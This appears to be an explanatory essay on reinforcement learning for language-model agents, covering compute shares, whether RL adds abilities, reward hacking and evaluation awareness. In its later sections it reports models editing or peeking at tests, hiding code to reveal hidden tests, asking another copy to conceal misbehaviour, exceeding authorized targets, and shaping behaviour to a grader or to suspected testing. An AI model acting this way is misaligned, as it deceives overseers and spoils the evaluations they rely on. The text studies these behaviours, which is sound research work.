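The team pretrained this model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic, so "human data" no longer exactly describes this stage, although the models that write such text learned from people. A shorter stage, called mid-training, used 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully. It extended the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000 and added records of agents at work to the training data.

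The team then used RL to train five versions of the model, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when not to answer. Each version practised in an environment, such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier supplied the reward. Merging the five sets of weights into one model took a few minutes and preserved most of what each version had gained. Finally, supervised fine-tuning filled the remaining gaps, such as harness formats the merged model did not know. ByteDance put supervised fine-tuning before RL when it trained UI-TARS-2, so the order of the later stages varies.

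### RL's share of the computing power

Pretraining accounts for most of the computing power behind K2-Horizon. OpenAI gives no breakdown for Astra in its announcement or its EU summary.

The most detailed figures are for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours spent on each stage. Building the base for the larger reasoning model took 1.12 million GPU-hours. Turning that base into the finished model took about 97,000 more, or 8% of the total, nearly all of it for RL. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers later continued their best RL run for 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1, which adds about 113,000 GPU-hours and raises that share to roughly 16%.

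These figures leave out experiments and failed runs, which used more than 90% of the computing for Olmo's RL but only 68.5% of the computing for pretraining. Including them would roughly double RL's share.

Two years earlier, the share was often tiny. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that all training after pretraining and context extension took 5,000 of 2.79 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. This probably understates RL's contribution, because DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from its R1 models, and the figure does not appear to include the compute used to train them.

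In June 2025, the industry analysts Patel and AJ wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that spending on RL was still generally small compared with pretraining, and they expected it to grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers a reason for that growth. In its experiments, the best share of training to devote to RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. The largest K2-Horizon model is about 550 times bigger than the 680-million-weight model, so the trend is only a weak guide to what frontier developers do.

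### Does RL add abilities?

A small share of the computing could still produce most of an agent's skill, or it could just make the model use more reliably what it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with a measure called pass@k. It gives a model credit for a problem if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

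$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RL raises the success rate on A to 90%, but the model no longer uses the approach that occasionally worked on B.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
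| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems. Before RL, it could solve both, given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion weights. The RL-trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, because when the researchers read the original model's answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one mathematics test, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24.

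They conclude that the RL methods they tested make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own account, is compatible with this. It credits pretraining with the ability to generate plausible solutions, which RL then sorts and improves. AlphaZero's training differed greatly because it began with a randomly initialized network, which would not have produced good chess in a few hundred attempts.

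Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might add more if developers ran it at a larger scale or let models interact with an environment over many turns. Later work gives both suggestions some support. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers reported ProRL, an unusually long RL run for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training covered logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code, and the trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weak.

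Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation based on small models whose training data they controlled completely. They pretrained the models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL did not improve pass@128 on problems in that range, because the models could already solve them. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 both on those problems and on longer ones. The models also needed some exposure to a problem's setting during pretraining. RL could build on a setting that made up 1% of the pretraining data, but 0.1% was too little.

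The results for agents are more favourable to RL. *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of RL, a knowledge-seeking agent's best result in two attempts was better than the original model's best in 16. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that RL brought no benefit on pure mathematics, in line with Yue and colleagues, but widened the range of problems the agent could solve when it had to look up one fact to find the next. The net gain was only four problems, with a single model.

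Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined where such gains come from in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* Their RL-trained agents completed more tasks than the original models even when both had many attempts. Yet when the researchers put a trained and an untrained model in the same situation, the trained one chose the better next action only 43% of the time in a grid game and 47% of the time in programming. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, those figures rose to 66% and 67%. RL had mainly taught the agents to recover from errors, and AutoGPT had failed in 2023 because it could not do this. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the agents had only a few turns, since recovering takes time.

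These findings suggest that the disagreement is partly about definitions. If a task needs 50 steps and the original model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole sequence about once in 70,000 attempts. It could already do every step, but few people would say it could do the task. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the right answer if the number of attempts, $k$, were astronomically large, so the measure is informative only when $k$ is realistic. On long tasks, a model that becomes reliable enough to succeed within a realistic number of attempts has in practice gained a new ability.

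All of this evidence comes from models much weaker than Astra. Making the same comparison on Astra would require the version from before RL. Outsiders could make the comparison on a large model using K2-Horizon's published intermediate versions.

### What carried over from the game-players

The basic loop of trying, scoring and adjusting has survived, along with several practical lessons. One is that practice tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. DeepMind selected tasks for its AdA agent this way, and language models need the same when trained with GRPO, a common algorithm. GRPO has a model attempt a task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward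 equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Olmo's developers therefore discarded problems that their model solved too often.

Generating experience also still takes most of the compute, as it did in AlphaZero's self-play. Morrison and colleagues found that generating attempts took 87% of the energy used in the final stages of training Olmo's larger reasoning model. The attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for them.

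K2-Horizon's five specialized RL-trained versions resemble DeepMind's separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. Unlike DeepMind, the K2 Team could merge its versions into one model, probably because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

### The boat and the coin

Researchers also learned from game-trained agents how RL goes wrong. In 2016, OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used the score as the reward, expecting the agent to learn to race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it circled, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

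This is reward hacking, and it happened because the reward measured points, while the designers wanted the agent to finish the race. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a different problem in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

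The reward in CoinRun was correct, but "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not favour the intended goal. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in even a small percentage of the training levels made the problem much less common.

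### Language models that cheat on tests

Language models have shown similar behaviour in programming, where the reward usually depends on passing a set of tests. Patel and AJ describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code. They compare this with an older robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. Anthropic reduced the problem in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring.

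A year later, cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

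The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The usual rule may underestimate that ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do and gives a result far beyond the longest tasks in the test. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

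GPT-5.6 Sol was not being rewarded during METR's test, so its behaviour also resembles that of the CoinRun agent. If passing the checks and doing the work properly had usually earned the same reward in training, the model could have learned to aim for the checks. This explanation is plausible, but METR did not test it and notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

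In all these cases, optimization favoured whatever the reward measured, including behaviour the designers had not thought of. Better measurement therefore helps. Zhang and colleagues reduced reward hacking in their small models by checking the steps of a solution as well as the answer, although few real tasks have steps that a program can check so exactly.

An agent can now understand what its designers meant. The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race that it was failing to finish, but a language model can explain what a test is for, infer that hidden tests exist and look for them. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation itself. Developers can tell a model in words which methods are off limits and train it to comply, which they could not do with the CoastRunners agent. But a model can also break a rule it can state, and try to hide that it did so. In some of the incidents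 that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

OpenAI reports that on a test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test itself after a known incident, so the result is weak evidence about kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

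METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It credited OpenAI's policy of not training the model based on what its private reasoning looks like, since such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions. METR warned that if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, the model might have learned to evade detection, and that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out.

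## What language-model agents know about AI, training and oversight

GPT-5.6 Sol could reason about METR's evaluation, presumably because its training text included a lot about AI and testing. But a model that knows how developers test AI systems may not act on that knowledge, and even when it does, it may not need the knowledge to behave as it does.

### How the knowledge gets in

Pretraining text includes research papers on training and testing language models, the code for many of the tests, product documentation, news reports and science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist for writing about AI, which flagged 9.3% of an ordinary pretraining set drawn from the web. That figure probably overstates how much of the text is informative about real AI, because the list also targeted evil machines in fiction, such as HAL 9000.

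Pretraining text about AI describes AI systems in general, and a model can learn to predict it without making a true statement about itself. In later training, as *Taken out of context* points out, developers reward the model for accurate statements about itself, so a chatbot that correctly names its maker is probably repeating what the maker taught it. The harness usually also gives the agent a description of its job and tools.

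Suppose a model has read a paper about a safety test. It has the knowledge if it can answer questions about the paper. It applies the knowledge to itself if it later encounters the test and recognizes that it is the system being tested. It uses the knowledge if it then behaves differently because of it. It needs the knowledge only if it would do its work worse without it.

*Taken out of context* defines a situationally aware model as one that knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like itself, can tell which of these stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The definition leaves open two questions: whether the model uses this knowledge, and whether it would be less capable without it. The second question matters most for the comparison with AlphaZero, but there is the least evidence on it.

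### Acting on a description

*Taken out of context* tested whether a model can act on a description it has only read. The researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then gave the model a question in English and asked how Pangolin would reply. The prompt did not mention German, and the model could not reason in writing before it answered.

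Training GPT-3 on 300 copies of the same sentence hardly helped. The model behaved as described in at most 6% of the tests, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised the rate to 17%. Facts about real AI systems also appear online in many different wordings, so ordinary pretraining is closer to training on paraphrases.

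Larger models did better. The task became harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, because the model then had to combine one document linking the company to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. The best model succeeded 9% of the time across the seven chatbots. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, which was much easier than following them. A model that talks fluently about AI may therefore be unable to act on what it says.

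Much of what people write about AI is wrong or out of date, so the researchers also tested whether a model learns which sources to trust. They attributed conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots to two fictional news outlets and, for 40 of the chatbots, included evidence about which outlet was right. For the other 20, GPT-3 repeated the more reliable outlet's description at least 92% of the time, even when that outlet had been right only three times out of four.

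These are old models, and 17% is a low success rate. The model was also playing a fictional chatbot, so the experiment tested how it applied a description to a role rather than whether it recognized a description of itself. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, tested models' knowledge of their own situation more directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering seven components of situational awareness. One is telling from a short excerpt whether a text comes from an evaluation or ordinary use, and later researchers have built whole benchmarks around this task.

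### Recognizing an evaluation

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which ones came from evaluations. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

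Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Needham's team had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance with GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that questions that work well for one model can be nearly useless for another, so they selected up to five for each model. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

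These scores partly reflect which model appears in the transcript, which is unrelated to whether the conversation is an evaluation. Every model rated conversations involving Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those involving other models, mostly because of how Opus 4.5 writes. In real conversations, the identity of the model in the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, when it should have explained none.

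A high score also doesn't mean that a model could reliably spot a test in practice. Suppose it recognizes 80% of evaluations and mistakes 20% of real conversations for them, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows. If one conversation in 1,000 is an evaluation, only 0.4% of the conversations it flags will be evaluations. Even so, a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would behave well in four tests out of five, and the results would give its developer a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

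### Imitation and patchy self-knowledge

A sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models know anything about themselves. Sorting transcripts is a classification task, and a spam filter sorts email without any representation of itself. The models in Li and colleagues' study also rated transcripts from their own developer's models much as they rated those from other developers' models, so they were not relying on recognizing their own writing. A model's statements about itself may also be imitation, since people have written many conversations in which a machine describes its thoughts and plans.

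The main experiment by Tice and colleagues gives this view some support. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was misaligned but useful for many goals. For some of the scenarios, the researchers had invented documents about an AI facing a similar choice and added them to the training text. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training as an assistant.

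| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios with similar documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The models apparently learned what an AI assistant does from text about AI, and chose their actions to match. This fits imitation better than self-knowledge, because all four had the same design and differed only in their training text. Models' statements about themselves still matter, because a model can act out a role it learned from stories. Some of the effect survived further training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with examples of well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time.

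Models' self-knowledge also seems patchy. *Taken out of context* reports that training a model on a sentence saying who was mayor of a town did not make it more likely to give the name when asked who the mayor was. A model could have the same trouble recalling a fact about itself when a question reverses the order in which it learned the fact, though newer models may do better.

GPT-5.4's answers in Li and colleagues' study show another kind of unevenness. When asked about the motivation behind conversations from two work-like benchmarks, it nearly always answered that the aim was to complete a practical task. When asked where the same conversations came from, it usually identified them as tests. The answers are compatible, because these benchmarks consist of realistic work. But a researcher who asked only the first question would have judged the model much less aware of testing than one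 who asked only the second.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It describes a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that was trained to report on the original's behaviour. This version outperformed existing monitoring methods, and part of its advantage over outside monitors came from sharing the original's weights. A model's internal activity therefore seems to contain some information about its behaviour that is hard to get from its output alone. But this version needed special training to report that information, and it did worse when it reasoned in words before answering. Without such training, a model's explanation of its own behaviour deserves less confidence than these results might suggest.

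### When the knowledge changes what a model does

Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by looking at whether a model's knowledge of tests and scoring changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues deliberately leave this out and measure whether a model can recognize an evaluation when asked. They treat the result as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

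Models sometimes raise the possibility that they are being tested without being asked. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval test that someone might have inserted an odd sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, later found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests. Two reports also found that models mentioned evaluations more often as training went on. Apollo and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental RL run, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports a rise from 20% to 80% over that model's training. The two sets of rates come from different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

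Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test, because it can recognize one without saying so. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview raises this possibility. Models that don't reason in writing mention evaluations less than 1% of the time, but they do not obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check more directly whether recognizing a test affects its behaviour. Several groups have found patterns of activity associated with recognizing a test, and when they changed those patterns, the model's behaviour on safety-related tasks changed too. Anthropic reports this kind of result in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7. This is better evidence that a model acts on its recognition of a test than a remark in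 its reasoning, which might have had no effect on what it did.

A small experiment in *Taken out of context* shows how knowledge from reading can affect RL. The researchers trained two copies of a language model on the chatbot descriptions but left Pangolin out of one copy's training text. They then used RL to train both on prompts that asked for a film review, with the reward

$$R = \text{sentiment} + 10 \times \text{German}$$

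The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more positive reviews. The German score is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. The copy that had never read about Pangolin learned to write glowing reviews in English and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. The other copy was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 updates and reached a reward of 9.16.

Both copies could write in German, but the prompt gave no reason to try it, so random exploration never found the larger reward. World of Bits had the same exploration problem with web forms. The text about Pangolin made German responses common enough for RL to reinforce. Text that describes how developers score models could likewise lead RL to reinforce behaviour the developers do not want, although this toy reward was far easier to exploit than a real one.

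### Beliefs about the grader

Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI have since found a related effect in a far more capable model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They wanted to know how far the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward. (A grader is an automated process that scores a model's output.)

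Ordinary tests make it hard to tell whether a model cares about the developer's intention or about the grader, because both kinds of model act identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by training two copies of the same version of o3 on different sets of invented documents to change their beliefs. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

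| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The documents were not in the prompt, so the late version was applying information from its training to its own situation, whereas GPT-3 had only played fictional chatbots.

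Højmark and colleagues tested whether the model had simply become better at following any preference it had read about. They used coding tasks with invented style preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. During the run, the grader's influence on the model tended to grow relative to that of other parties. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the balance between them changed comparatively little. RL seems to have made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, although the strength of the trend varied from task to task.

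They also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Reward hacking can therefore accompany a more general tendency to follow the grader, at least in a model deliberately trained to hack rewards.

The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun needed no concept of a reward or of anyone giving one. The late version of o3 adjusted its behaviour to the scoring process itself, which required it to represent that process. Højmark and colleagues use the term reward-seeking only for this second kind of behaviour. They expect more RL to encourage it, because working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well in almost every training environment.

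Their results are for unreleased versions of one model, o3, and its safety training before release might have changed them. But related behaviour has turned up elsewhere. They cite Anthropic's finding that versions of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output accordingly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, which they partly misunderstood.

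An interest in a scorer is much narrower than what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which also includes how an agent might gain and keep power over people. But such an interest does meet his requirement that an agent use what it knows about its situation when choosing what to do.

### Would a model be less capable without it?

Nothing so far shows that an agent needs to know about AI to be good at its work. In an early test, Tice and colleagues filtered the training data for one of their four models so that it contained little about AI. After the same further training, this model averaged 0.48 on seven general benchmarks, against 0.49 for the model trained on ordinary web text. The two scored within two percentage points of each other on six of the seven. On the last, which involves manipulating the letters in words, the filtered model scored 28% and the other 33%. With only one training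 run per model, that difference could easily be chance.

So the text about AI contributed almost nothing to performance on these benchmarks. But the benchmarks mostly test factual knowledge, school mathematics, everyday reasoning and the ability to follow instructions, and facts about the solver are no more relevant to a school science question than to a chess move. Self-knowledge might help with long tasks that involve tools and other people, but these models are too weak to attempt them. Tice and colleagues also did not use RL. They kept basic facts about AI in the filtered text and later trained the model as an assistant, so it still had some information about what it was.

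Removing text more precisely might solve part of this problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies how to filter dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data token by token instead of by whole documents. Its researchers expect their findings to extend to text about alignment and evaluation, but they did not test this.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) went much further in *Introducing talkie*, training a model with 13 billion weights only on English text published before 1931. They compared talkie with a model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computing power on modern web text. Talkie did about as well on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Excluding questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap.

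Talkie was far worse at programming. Given a few examples of code in Python, a programming language from 1991, it could solve only some very simple problems. In its best solution, it took a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter and changed a plus sign to a minus so that the function decoded the message instead. This is impressive for a model that has read almost nothing about computers, but an agent would need far more skill to do a day's work.

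The smaller TypewriterLM has an even earlier cutoff, 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that it correctly answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions. Talkie scored 56% and the modern Qwen3-4B scored 77%, while GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 51%. Guessing would get about 25%. TypewriterLM was trained on only 54 billion tokens, and scanned books from that period are full of transcription errors. Levine and colleagues found that such errors can cut what a model learns from a given amount of computing by 70%. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the value of text on AI.

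Neither model is completely free of modern influence. Talkie knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations because its filters missed some later text. Its developers also used Claude models to judge and improve its conversation, and after that training an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists. Even so, these models show that a network can learn to use language and numbers reasonably well with almost no information about machines like itself. They can't show whether a capable modern agent could do without that information, because the cutoff also removes computing, modern science and nearly everything else that such an agent works with.

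An agent that writes software for training language models needs to know how training works. If developers removed text about training from their models' training data, the models would be worse at work the developers particularly value.

Most other jobs seem to require more modest self-knowledge, which an agent can get even if its pretraining text never mentioned AI. Voyager got what it needed in Minecraft from a record of its own attempts. An office agent could keep a similar record of which programs it handles badly and when it should ask for help.

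RL might also restore some of the knowledge that filtering removes. An agent trained under thousands of different graders has an incentive to learn what they have in common, whether or not it has read about graders. The o3 results don't show whether this happens, because o3 had surely read about graders before its RL began.

Researchers could run a direct test by giving the same RL on long computer tasks to two equally capable models, one of them pretrained without text on AI. They could then compare how much work each model completes and how well it recognizes an evaluation. If the filtered model did the work equally well but knew less about its situation, developers could choose how much their agents know. If it became equally aware during RL, filtering the pretraining text would only have delayed that awareness.
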